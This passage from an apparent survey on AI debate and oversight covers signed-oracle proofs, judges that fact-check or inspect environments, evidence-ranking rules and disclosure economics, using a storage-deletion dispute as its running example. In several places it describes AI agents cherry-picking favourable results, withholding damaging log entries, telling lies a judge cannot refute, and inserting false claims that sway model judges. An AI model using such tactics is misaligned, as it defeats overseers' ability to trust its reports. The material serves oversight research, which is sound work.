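where 1 means that the computation accepts. The verifier takes the place of the judge, and at first there is no opponent. For example, an employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employee's medical records are w, the conclusion is x, and the oracle is a physician who answers questions about the records.

Ideally, the verifier would learn only that the claim is true, a property called zero knowledge. Chiesa and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which the verifier may learn something about w but must not be able to recover it or find another w that would pass. They prove that even this weaker requirement is impossible to meet for some computations.

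### The secret molecule

In the example, a prospective partner wants evidence that an AI-designed drug molecule has certain properties, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. The oracle is a laboratory that tests molecules, and the partner has to submit the structure to request a test result.

In this example, a table has 2ᵐ rows, one for each possible molecule, and m columns, one for each test. Each entry is 0 if the molecule passes the test and 1 if it fails. The claim is that some row contains only zeros. Chiesa and colleagues assume that each entry is set by an independent coin flip, so a given row is all zeros with probability 2⁻ᵐ. With 40 tests, there are about a trillion rows, and on average one contains only zeros. Finding such a row by checking them one at a time would take unreasonably long.

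Suppose someone invents a protocol that convinces the partner and keeps the molecule secret. A cheat could pick a molecule at random and run the honest prover's program, but feed it false laboratory results in which that molecule passes every test. Now compare two situations:

- The molecule really does pass every test, and an honest prover says so. The partner should accept.
- No molecule passes every test, and the cheat sends exactly the same messages. The partner should reject.

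The laboratory's answers differ between the two situations only in the row for the chosen molecule. A partner who never asks about that row sees the same messages and test results in both, and so reaches the same verdict. To tell the situations apart, the partner must ask the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A protocol that reliably exposes cheats therefore also reveals the molecule's structure to an honest partner.

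The proof puts a number on this. Let α be the probability that an honest prover fails to convince the partner, β the probability that a cheat succeeds, and ε the probability that the partner can recover a passing molecule. Then

α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)^(2ᵐ)

The right-hand side is the probability that no molecule in the table passes every test, which is more than 0.36 for large m. If α and β are both 1%, the secret leaks with probability at least 34%. Giving the partner more time doesn't help, as long as the time stays polynomial in the length of the computation.

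Adding an opponent doesn't help either. If both debaters know the molecule, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the prover knows it, the molecule has to stay hidden from the opponent and the judge together, since they might cooperate. One could then treat the opponent and judge as a single verifier, which is the case already ruled out. This step assumes an honest opponent needs only a reasonable amount of computing time.

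The theorem rules out a method that works for every computation, but methods suited to particular computations may still exist. Real test results are not random, and a chemist can often predict some from others. A less revealing query might also be enough. For example, to learn whether a volume has a service attached, the judge may need only the volume's identifier, which is rarely a secret.

### What changes when the oracle signs

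The partner has to query the laboratory because it cannot otherwise tell whether a reported answer is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues therefore have the oracle respond to each query q with the answer a and a signature that covers both q and a. Anyone with the verification key can then check the answer without repeating the query.

The prover could run the computation and send the verifier every query, answer and signature. The verifier would check the signatures and confirm that the computation accepts. No opponent is necessary, because a prover with a false claim would have to forge at least one signed answer. But the queries would reveal the molecule's secret structure, and the verifier would have to check the whole record.

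The prover instead keeps the record private and proves that it has one that would pass the check. Checking a record of signed answers is an ordinary computation that never contacts the laboratory, and cryptographers already know how to prove the result of such a computation without revealing its inputs. The prover encodes its proof so that errors show up when a few random places are checked. It commits to the whole proof with a hash tree, then reveals the places the verifier picks. The encoding ensures that these places disclose nothing about the molecule.

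A cheat might have about a three-in-four chance of getting through one such session, so the two sides repeat it. After 100 sessions, the chance is below one in a trillion. The prover's work grows with the length of the computation, but the verifier's grows only with the logarithm of that length. The verifier contacts the oracle only once, to get the verification key.

This result covers every computation that uses an oracle, but it rests on several assumptions:

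- The signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key secret.
- The signer sees every query, including the molecule's structure, and keeps it private.
- Nobody can forge signatures or find two texts with the same hash, even with access to the signed oracle.
- A cheating prover has limited computing power.
- The oracle always gives the same answer to the same query.
- Everyone accepts the computation D as the right test, and the public claim identifies which molecule or employee it concerns.

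Chiesa and colleagues present this as an alternative to debate, since trust in a signer replaces the assumption that one debater is honest. That replacement would be worthwhile for some disputes. The storage company could write a program that accepts a deletion only if nothing is attached to the volume, no schedule includes it and a backup exists elsewhere. If the cloud provider signed the answers to the program's queries, the agent could prove that the volume passes without showing the judge anything else in the account. The agent couldn't skip the schedule query, because the program requires it.

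However, someone has to think of every condition in advance. If a program's author had forgotten to check where the backups were, the program would have approved a deletion like the one at PocketOS. In the story debates, opponents helped largely by finding evidence that the judge didn't know to ask for, and a signed oracle doesn't replace that.

The assumption that answers stay fixed also fits an agent's surroundings poorly. The answer to "What is attached to this volume?" can change every hour, so the query has to include a time. Nobody can repeat the query after that time has passed, which makes a signed answer especially valuable. But an agent that chooses the time could ask repeatedly and present only the most convenient answer, much as the research agents chose the best of five experiments. The company could prevent this by having the program set the times.

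## Judges who can check facts or inspect the environment

A judge who can repeat a query needs a signed answer less. In the storage dispute, for example, the company could give the judge a read-only login to its cloud account. However, in an experiment from April 2026, judges who could check a few facts made more mistakes than judges who could check none.

### Fact-checking in three invented worlds

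One person ran the experiment and posted it on an online forum. It used page-length descriptions of three invented continents, which Claude Opus 4.6 had filled with political and historical detail, so no judge could know the facts from training. Each of the 106 questions had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and most required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact. The blockade had strengthened it, because the state had to develop iron smelting and eventually produced more iron than it had ever produced bronze.

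Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, one for each answer. Both could read the description, and each made three statements. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It saw only the debate, but it could send a limited number of queries to a fact-checker, another copy of the larger model that had the description. In each query, the judge asked whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the fact-checker replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". With three debates per question, there were 318 debates for each combination of judge and query limit. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

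| Queries allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates only) | not tested |

Allowing the larger judge a single query raised the number of dishonest wins from about 6 to about 28. The result with 20 queries, no dishonest wins in 39 debates, is encouraging but weak, because it would occur about one time in eight even if the true rate had stayed at 5.3%.

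The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries to the fact-checker but wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had rejected a statement by the honest side that was true or nearly true. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty of 200 units of iron had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

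About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, got a "yes", and concluded that this side had the better case. In the blockade debate, for instance, the dishonest side argued that the Compact had lost access to eastern tin, but confirming this wouldn't show whether the Compact's economy ended up weaker. The storage judge could make the same mistake by confirming that nothing is attached to the volume and then approving the deletion.

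These results come from one person's work with a single family of small, older models. The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without queries, so it had far more room to get worse than to improve. A more careful fact-checker would also have prevented many of the judge's new mistakes.

Judges can benefit from debate without any tools of their own. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to some of the models arguing over school mathematics problems, but not to the judge. They measured how much a method rewards honesty by

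log p₁ − log p₀

where p₁ is the judge's confidence in a model arguing for the true answer, and p₀ is its confidence in the model when it argues for the false one. Debate scored highest of the methods they tested, while consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone. The test was small, with 100 questions and one judge model.

### Choosing what to check

The judges in the invented worlds had to choose which of six statements to check. In the pixel and circuit games, the opponent picks the point to check, and it knows where the other side's case is weakest.

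One of the programming debates run by Elasky and colleagues shows how a critic can direct a judge's check. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of n connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a number s. It rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, then tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program accepted this request, although the sum for three points must be at least 5, so the judge rejected the program.

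This works only if the judge carries out the check. Elasky and colleagues reviewed how judges had reached their correct verdicts. In the three model pairings where debate helped, judges had verified something independently in 91% to 100% of these cases. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges did so in 31% and 53% of cases, compared with 82% and 67% when they heard only the side defending the program. Judges in these two pairings tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it, so adding a critic led them to check less.

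A well-chosen check can also save a lot of work. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a small model to judge whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. The judge decides what to check and when to stop, and a second model, the probe, operates the computer to find the evidence. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge without this training, requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge instructed the probe to look for a slide without notes, and stopped when the probe found one.

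In another task, the probe had to check whether a setting was off. The trained judge specified which menu to open, and the probe finished in two steps. When GPT-5.4 specified only the setting, the probe took nine steps and failed to find it. An opponent who has read an agent's log could help the judge in the same way, for example by naming the schedule that contains the nightly job.

### Looking at the environment instead of the log

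Two recent projects compare judges that inspect an agent's environment with judges that only read a record of its work. In both, a single judge decides whether the agent has completed its task, without hearing a debate.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks in desktop applications. People then judged whether each of 120 attempts had succeeded. A model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps that seemed most informative, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. A checking program instead read the application's final state, for instance from its files and databases. The program's verdict matched the human one on 113 of the 120 attempts, and the model judge's matched on 95.

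Many of the differences were hard to see on a screen. In one case, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into the same cell. The screenshot looked almost right, but the file clearly showed the mistake. In command-line tasks, the final screenshot might no longer show the decisive error message.

The checking programs agreed with people on 85.2% of the tasks before Wei and colleagues' system repaired them, and on 94.1% afterwards. One of the faulty programs was meant to check whether an agent had tagged three photographs. It looked for the tag in the wrong database, got an error because the table it queried was not there, and recorded the tag as missing. Someone searching for the nightly job could make the same mistake by treating a failed search as one that found nothing. Maxwell's receipts, which record whether a call succeeded, would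 help prevent this.

A model judge helped find these faults. In 450 practice tasks, its verdict differed from the checking program's in 159, and the program was at fault in 76 of them. The system repaired 68. A model judge may therefore be useful for testing a checker even if it is less reliable than the checker. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that no program could fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect the right boxes, so the figure of 113 out of 120 applies only to tasks suited to this kind of checking.

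A judge model with tools can decide what to inspect as it goes, whereas someone has to write a checking program in advance. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines such a judge as one that bases its verdict on explicit checks and their results. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of this kind on 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts. The tasks involved web search, files and databases, or office software. For all but the web search tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge explore it.

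Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. F1 is the measure described earlier for AgentMonBench. A judge that accepted every attempt would score about 67 if half the attempts had succeeded. Access to the environment clearly helped, but the judges were still far from reliable.

The gains were also uneven. In a smaller follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower on the file tasks with tools (62.7) than without them (69.8). With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 9% of successful attempts on the same tasks, down from 30%, but it still accepted about half of the failed ones. Wrongly accepting a failed attempt is the more harmful error when the action is an irreversible deletion.

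Most of the remaining mistakes came after the judge had gathered its evidence. In every type of task, at least three quarters of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures in its standard mode involved misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from correct evidence. One task required an agent to move every file with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each behind. The judge found all seven pairs and recognised that the instructions could mean moving every copy. It still passed the work because it considered the agent's looser reading "defensible", which an opponent could have challenged.

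A confident claim can also outweigh what a judge has seen. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four model judges tools and a full record of the agent's work. They also told the judges, in one false sentence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and found that it did not meet some of the requirements or, if the work had really failed, that it met all of them. Adding that sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the work.

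In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models in this study reached the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the supposed expert. They changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, so telling them to look harder would probably not help. A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced corrections of wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%.

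This wasn't a debate either, so no opponent could contradict the false sentence, but a debater could easily write one like it. Brown and colleagues found that a note claiming the work had a particular fault influenced the judge much more than a note asking it to check for that fault. Debate rules could therefore require debaters to tell the judge where to look and forbid them from reporting other reviewers' conclusions.

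### What it takes to repeat an observation

Repeating an observation can mean rereading a state, rerunning a test or repeating an act, and these place very different demands on the judge.

| What the judge repeats | Example from the storage dispute | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a state | Listing the attached services again | The state as it was at the disputed moment |
| Running a test | Blocking access again to see whether anything fails | The same starting state and conditions |
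| An irreversible act | Deleting the volume | A copy, because the original can be deleted only once |

Rereading usually takes the least work, but it shows the present state, which may have changed since the agent made its listing. To check the listing, the judge needs a snapshot, a copy of the state saved at that moment. Wei and colleagues save the final state of each practice run so that they can test a repaired checker on exactly the same evidence. Someone has to take the snapshot before the dispute begins, and it has to cover everything relevant. A snapshot of the storage volume, for example, would not include a job schedule kept on another machine.

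The query also has to leave the evidence unchanged. Many systems record when somebody last opened a file, so a judge who opens the files on the volume to see whether they matter may overwrite the date that would show whether anyone still uses them. Wang and colleagues' probe works through menus and windows, which inevitably changes what is on the screen, so they give each judge in a comparison its own copy of the environment.

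Outside services are harder to control. Shi and colleagues excluded web searches on topics like shopping and travel because prices and pages change too quickly, and they still list unreliable network connections as a limitation. The company in the storage dispute could save a copy of its own systems but not its supplier's. If the agent relied on a supplier's reply that has since changed, a signed result from the time may be the only good evidence left.

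Randomness can keep a replay from matching the original run even when nothing outside has changed. Wang and colleagues note that replaying an agent's actions may not recreate the same final state, and that two identical screenshots can come from different states, such as when one has an unsaved edit. They tested only on attempts that had the same outcome in six repetitions. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a judge in a real dispute can't discard the unstable cases. Six matching results also leave some doubt, because a process that fails one time in ten still succeeds six times in a row 53% of the time.

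An exact repeat of a test can have the same flaws as the original. Rerunning the agent's one-hour afternoon test would confirm that the agent reported the result honestly, but the test would miss the nightly job again.

The judge can test an irreversible action on a copy. Deleting a copy of the volume would show what the command removes, including any backups stored in the same place, but not how customers or outside systems would react to losing the real data. After the real deletion, the judge can no longer inspect the original state and must rely on snapshots and records made beforehand.

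### When a plausible outcome is not a typical one

Sometimes the best evidence about an action is a simulation of what would happen next. Irving and colleagues extend the halving method from their prime-counting debate to such simulations. One debater, Alice, states what the simulated world looks like halfway through and at the end. The debaters then keep halving the disputed part of the simulation until they reach a single step, which the judge can check.

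This works only if each step has one correct result. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

Suppose the nightly job instead reads the storage volume at random, with a 10% chance each night. Alice presents a simulated month in which the job never reads it and concludes that the company can delete the data. Each simulated night is believable, because the job has a 90% chance of not reading the volume. Bob can keep halving the month without finding a faulty step, even though the chance of 30 such nights in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

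Before the simulation starts, the debaters could instead agree on a random seed, which fixes every random choice. The simulation would then have only one correct result, and halving would work again. However, Irving and colleagues doubt that real AI systems could learn to debate this way, especially where small changes have large effects.

Bob could also point to a measurement over the whole month that looks wrong. Here, he could say the job should have read the volume about three times but never did. Irving and colleagues don't expect such a measurement to exist in every case. Bob could instead present a second, equally plausible simulated month in which the job does read the volume. This would show that one simulation can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic to cast doubt on a typical simulation. Irving and colleagues leave the problem unsolved.

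In the storage example, the judge could ask for many simulations with seeds that neither debater chose. Out of 100 simulated months, about 96 would include at least one read. But the judge would have to check a claim about 100 simulations instead of one. Irving and colleagues point out that even a debate about a simple average has to keep splitting the data into smaller sets, so its length grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

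Real observations can mislead in the same way. If an agent watches the volume for one night and sees no activity, that observation is weak evidence about the month. An agent that repeats a random test until it gets the result it wants is in Alice's position.

### The cost of a check

Inspecting a live system takes time and computing power, so it makes sense to start with evidence that takes less of both. *VAGEN*, a judging system described in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), looks first at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then at earlier screenshots, and inspects the live environment only if these aren't enough to decide. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues' trained judge agreed with the correct outcome 74.1% of the time without live checks and 82.0% of the time with up to two rounds of them. Most of the gain came from the first round.

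Debate can reduce the number of checks a judge needs, because the threat of a check can keep debaters honest even if no one carries it out. Suppose an argument contains forty factual claims, and each takes a system administrator ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours, but checking only the one the opponent disputes would take ten minutes. Much of the theory has the same aim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgment as an oracle and looks for debates that need few queries to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge can often decide after reading very few bits. They also proved that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the number of bits the judge must read grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the input's length.

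The threat is effective only while the check is still possible. Before the deletion, an opponent can demand a new listing of the storage volume, but afterwards the demand would be useless unless someone had kept a snapshot.

The threat also depends on the checker being accurate. Suppose an honest debater makes forty true statements and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements. A single random check has a 5% chance of giving an unfair result. But on average two of the forty would fail if checked, and an opponent who can guess which ones will demand a check on one of them. The statement about the undisputed penalty payment would have been an ideal target. Even the repaired programs in OpenComputer disagreed with people on 2.7% of individual requirements.

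A debater who expects to lose may also risk lying. If the opponent would catch the lie three times out of four, lying still wins one debate in four, which is better than certain defeat. The threat of being caught should work better when debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, because nobody then has to start with a losing position.

Debaters should not be able to demand checks without limit or penalty, because a dishonest debater could then dispute one true claim after another until the judge runs out of time. The cat-and-dog game avoids this by giving each debater a single pixel. A debate over an agent's action could similarly allow each side one time-consuming check, or penalise a debater whose challenge fails.

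The experiment with invented worlds didn't test any of this, because the judge chose the queries and the debaters could not demand one. A follow-up that gave the same few queries to the debaters could show whether the extra mistakes came from limited access to the facts or from letting the judge, who knew least about them, choose the queries.

In the storage dispute, listing the attached services again and searching the job schedule would take seconds, while a wrong deletion could destroy data permanently. The company should always run both checks, even if no opponent asks for them. Threatening to check is more useful when the test is expensive, such as running a copy of the company's systems for a month without the volume.

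## Evidence that only one debater holds

In the image and story debates, both sides had seen all the possible evidence, so each knew what to challenge. An agent has read its own log, but its opponent may not have, and the opponent may hold records the agent has never seen. The judge can then verify the evidence each side presents but doesn't know what other evidence either side could have presented.

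Two bodies of theory deal with this problem. Work on debate rules covers how a judge can set terms that favour the side with more evidence, and the economics of disclosure covers what a judge should conclude when someone stays silent.

### Measuring what each side could have shown

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models two informed agents who argue for different courses of action. The true situation determines which records each agent can present, and neither can forge one. The judge knows how likely each possible situation is, but not which one is real. Before the debate, the judge publishes a rule that gives each agent's chance of winning for every possible pair of submissions. Both agents then submit at the same time, and each cares only about winning. The error is the probability that the wrong side wins when both play as well as they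 can.

In one example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage tend to come with higher or lower productivity. Two economists arguing opposite sides know every historical case. One side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more and has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four, so the politician still can't tell which side has more.

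However, the economist with 32 cases has more to choose from. If the politician announced a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, that economist would be more likely to have one, even though the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages.

A random ranking applies the same idea more systematically. The judge lists every submission that either side could conceivably make, puts the list in random order and publishes it. Whoever submits the higher-ranked item wins. Each side should therefore submit the highest-ranked item it has, and doesn't need to know what the other side holds. If the right side can make w different submissions and the wrong side can make l, the best-ranked of them all is equally likely to be any one, so the wrong side wins with probability

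l / (w + l)

The table applies this formula to 32 records on the right side and 8 on the wrong side, with no record supporting both.

| Records each side must show | Possible submissions, right side | Possible submissions, wrong side | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 8/40 = 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 28/524 = 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 56/5,016 = 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 70/36,030 = 0.2% |

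Asking for more records helps because the number of possible sets grows much faster for the side with more to choose from. If the judge asked for nine, the wrong side could not comply. But the judge would have to check up to 18 records instead of eight, and would have to know in advance that the wrong side had fewer than nine.

With 200 historical periods to draw on, each side has about 65 million conceivable sets of four. To avoid writing out the order, the judge could publish a random string, hash it together with each submission and the submitting side's name, and rank the submissions by their hashes. A computer could search 35,960 sets for the best hash almost instantly.

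### When each side knows what the other could show

Heckett and Conitzer found a much better rule for debates in which each side knows the other's options, as two debaters would if they had read both logs. The judge marks some possible submissions at random, separately for each side. A marked submission beats an unmarked one. For each pair of marked submissions, one from each side, the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner, and publishes all the results.

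Their worked example uses the same 32 and 8 records in sets of four. The judge marks each set with a probability of about 0.45%. On average, the right side then has 162 marked sets and the wrong side has 0.3. Most of the time the wrong side has none, and the right side wins by submitting any marked set. Otherwise, the right side looks for a marked set that beats everything marked on the wrong side. If it has x marked sets and the wrong side has y, the chance that no such set exists is

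(1 − 2⁻ʸ)ˣ

The chance of error is negligible with 162 marked sets against one and about 0.6% with 162 against five, but the wrong side has exactly five marked sets less than once in 50,000 times. Heckett and Conitzer put the overall chance of error below 0.0035%, more than 50 times lower than under the ranking rule.

The two rules also behave differently as the imbalance in evidence grows. Let r be the ratio of the right side's options to the wrong side's. Under the ranking rule, the error is 1/(1 + r), so doubling a large ratio roughly halves the error. When each side knows the other's options, the smallest achievable error falls faster than 1/r, 1/r², or one over any other polynomial in r. For r of at least 4, their simplest bound on it is

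e^(−√r/2) + (e/2)^(−r/2) + (1/e) · r^(−log₄(log₄(r)/e))

This bound describes what happens when r is very large and guarantees little at ordinary ratios. At r = 4 it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. For the sets of four, where r is about 514, it gives 3.8%, whereas Heckett and Conitzer reached 0.0035% by dividing the possibilities more finely. With single records, 32 against 8, the marking argument guarantees an error of about 16%, only slightly better than the 20% from ranking. Mutual knowledge therefore helps most when one side has far more options than the other.

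Heckett and Conitzer also prove that no rule can always do much better than ranking when the sides don't know each other's options. In their proof, the right side always holds all m possible records, while the wrong side holds a random n of them. The right side learns nothing about the wrong side's records from its own. The wrong side works out how it would play if it also held all m records, and plays that way whenever it has the record it needs, which happens n/m of the time. If both sides held all m records, each would win half the time on average, so the wrong side can win at least n/(2m) of the time. With m = 32 and n = 8, that is 12.5%. They constructed this case to be difficult, so other disputes with 32 records against 8 may allow a lower error.

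Extra evidence can even hurt the right side. Suppose there are three records, called rock, paper and scissors. In each situation, the wrong side holds one of them and the right side holds the one that beats it. A judge who uses the rules of the children's game never makes a mistake. If the right side instead holds all three, it no longer knows which one its opponent has, and the judge's error rate is at least one in six under any rule.

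Marking works only if the side that should win knows the other side's options. The judge doesn't know which side that is, so both sides need access to both logs. If only the opponent could see the agent's log, the rule would favour the opponent even when the agent was right.

### Records made to order

These figures depend on the amount of evidence, not its content. In the storage dispute, one active entry in the job schedule should outweigh any number of listings with nothing attached. The model allows for this because the judge can publish a rule under which such an entry always wins, but the judge must think of the decisive entry in advance. Ranking suits questions where the number of examples indicates the answer, such as whether a software change made crashes more or less common.

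Heckett and Conitzer's example uses historical cases, which an economist can't create, but an agent can create new records by listing the attached services every minute, and the harness will sign every listing. Suppose the wrong side turns its 8 records into 128 by repeating its queries, while the right side still has 32. With one record each, the error rises from 20% to 80%. With sets of four, it rises from 0.2% to 99.7%, because larger sets magnify the advantage of whichever side has more records. The marking rule doesn't prevent this, since giving the wrong side more options can never reduce its chance of winning.

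The side that is right could also generate records, but the outcome would then depend on which agent could run more queries. A judge could instead count all listings of attached services as one record, or accept only results from a list of queries fixed before the agents began work. Someone would still have to decide which records were really separate. The judge should also wait until the logs are closed before drawing the random order. Otherwise, an agent could keep making new records until one ranked near the top.

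### What silence tells the judge

A judge can also learn from what a debater fails to produce. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples. They know that the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie about the number.

If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have got a better price by saying there were at least three. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. A seller who understands this gains nothing by being vague, and states the true number.

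Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. This argument holds only if the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

A numbered log, like Maxwell's, can provide that check. If an agent presents a log as complete but entry 212 is missing, the judge can assume the missing entry is the most damaging one plausible. In the storage dispute, that might be the schedule entry for the nightly job.

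Gaps mean much less when a debater shows only extracts. If an agent shows ten lines from a log of 5,000, nearly all of the 4,990 missing entries will be routine. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer concludes that none of the others is more favourable than the weakest one shown. A judge should similarly treat the ten lines as the ten most favourable the agent could find. Milgrom's argument assumes that every piece of data is an independent measure of quality, which is seldom true of log entries.

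The harness could make the gaps more informative by giving the judge an index of the number, tool and target of every call, but not the results. The judge would then see that the agent had searched the job schedule but had not shown the result. The agent might have an honest reason for this, such as confidentiality, so the judge needs a way to hear that reason before assuming the worst. If the result is confidential, a proof based on a signed record might answer the judge's question without revealing the result.

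### When silence is ambiguous

In Milgrom's example, the buyer decides how much to buy, so every improvement in the buyer's opinion benefits the salesman. A debate judge often has only two choices, and Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that the informed party may not reveal everything in that case.

Suppose the evidence for a deletion can have any strength from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the judge should allow the deletion only if the strength is at least 60. Every agent whose evidence has a strength of 20 or more says only that it is "at least 20". The average strength among these agents is 60, so the judge allows all of their deletions, including the half with strength below 60 that it should have blocked. The agents with strong evidence have no reason to be more precise, because the judge allows their deletions anyway.

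A judge can prevent this by treating "at least 20" as exactly 20. Agents with stronger evidence then have to reveal it to win. Rewarding debaters according to the judge's final confidence, as Arnesen and colleagues did in training, would also give them a reason to be precise.

Silence is also harder to interpret when the judge doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

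Grossman's apples can show how large this effect is. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and there is a probability u that the seller never counted them. A seller who did count can prove the number but cannot prove not having counted. Buyers who hear nothing have to average over the uncounted boxes, which hold 50 apples on average, and the counted boxes whose sellers are hiding a low number. Sellers who have counted then stay silent whenever the number is below

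100√u / (1 + √u)

and buyers value a silent seller's box as if it held exactly that many. If half of all sellers never count, the cutoff is about 41 apples. If one in ten never counts, it is 24, and if one in a hundred never counts, it is still 9. Even a small chance of honest ignorance gives sellers with bad news somewhere to hide.

If an agent doesn't mention the job schedule, judges can't tell from its silence whether it never searched the schedule or found the nightly job and withheld the result. An index of the agent's calls shows whether the search took place. But an agent that expects judges to punish withheld results may avoid searching, so that it has no results to withhold.

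The company can prevent this by requiring a schedule search before any proposed deletion. The judge then knows that the agent has the result and can count the agent's silence against it, as with a seller who has counted the apples. This works only for searches the company thinks to require, so the judge needs someone with a reason to run the others.

### Giving the opponent the log

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when competition between interested parties helps a judge reach the right decision. With only one interested party, the judge has to know what evidence could exist and what that party wants in order to recognise when its silence is suspicious. Competition doesn't always remove the need for this knowledge, but when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a judge who lacks it can reach the right decision.

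According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. That party must also be able to prove it. In the storage dispute, the opponent wants the judge to know about the nightly job, but can't prove its claim if the only record of the job is in a log that the opponent can't read.

Giving the opponent the whole log also changes what its silence means. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the log contains a line that should stop the deletion. If the opponent has not seen the log, its failure to quote such a line leaves the chance at 10%. If it has seen the log and would find the line six times in ten, roughly the best hit rate in Sun and colleagues' tests of AI monitors, its silence lowers the chance to

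(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If an opponent that finds damaging lines nine times in ten searched the log and reported none, the chance that the log contains one would fall to about 1%. The judge therefore has to know how good the opponent is at searching, which a company could measure by planting damaging lines in practice logs.

Access to the log is therefore useful even if the opponent never quotes from it. However, the opponent may read confidential material, and it may quote old or irrelevant lines to waste the agent's turns. Neither problem justifies letting the agent choose what its opponent sees, since the agent would leave out the line that mattered. If some entries must stay hidden, someone other than the agent should select them and tell the judge how many are hidden.

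Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using the same trained model for both sides. This makes the debaters equally skilled, but it doesn't help an opponent who has never seen the relevant record.

Irving and colleagues also propose sharing activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it produces its output. Each debater would receive the other's activations from earlier turns as additional input. During training, these numbers would be treated as fixed, so that a debater could not learn to manipulate the other by adjusting its own activations. Irving and colleagues wanted to make good play easier to learn, and they expected intentional lies to become "trivial to discover if not to refute".

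An agent's activations might reveal more than a log does, such as traces of the agent reading the schedule entry and deciding not to mention it. But finding those traces wouldn't prove the lie to the judge. The judge can't interpret activations, so an opponent who says "the agent's activations show that it knows about the nightly job" is asking the judge to accept another private observation.

The log and the activations could work well together, because the opponent could use the activations to decide what to look for and then quote a line from the log. However, Irving and colleagues did not test sharing activations, and an opponent would have to learn to interpret them reliably before its silence was very informative.

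### A second message in true evidence

A debater who wins with true evidence can also use it to influence what the judge believes about another question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can choose evidence that proves the danger and also suggests poor maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

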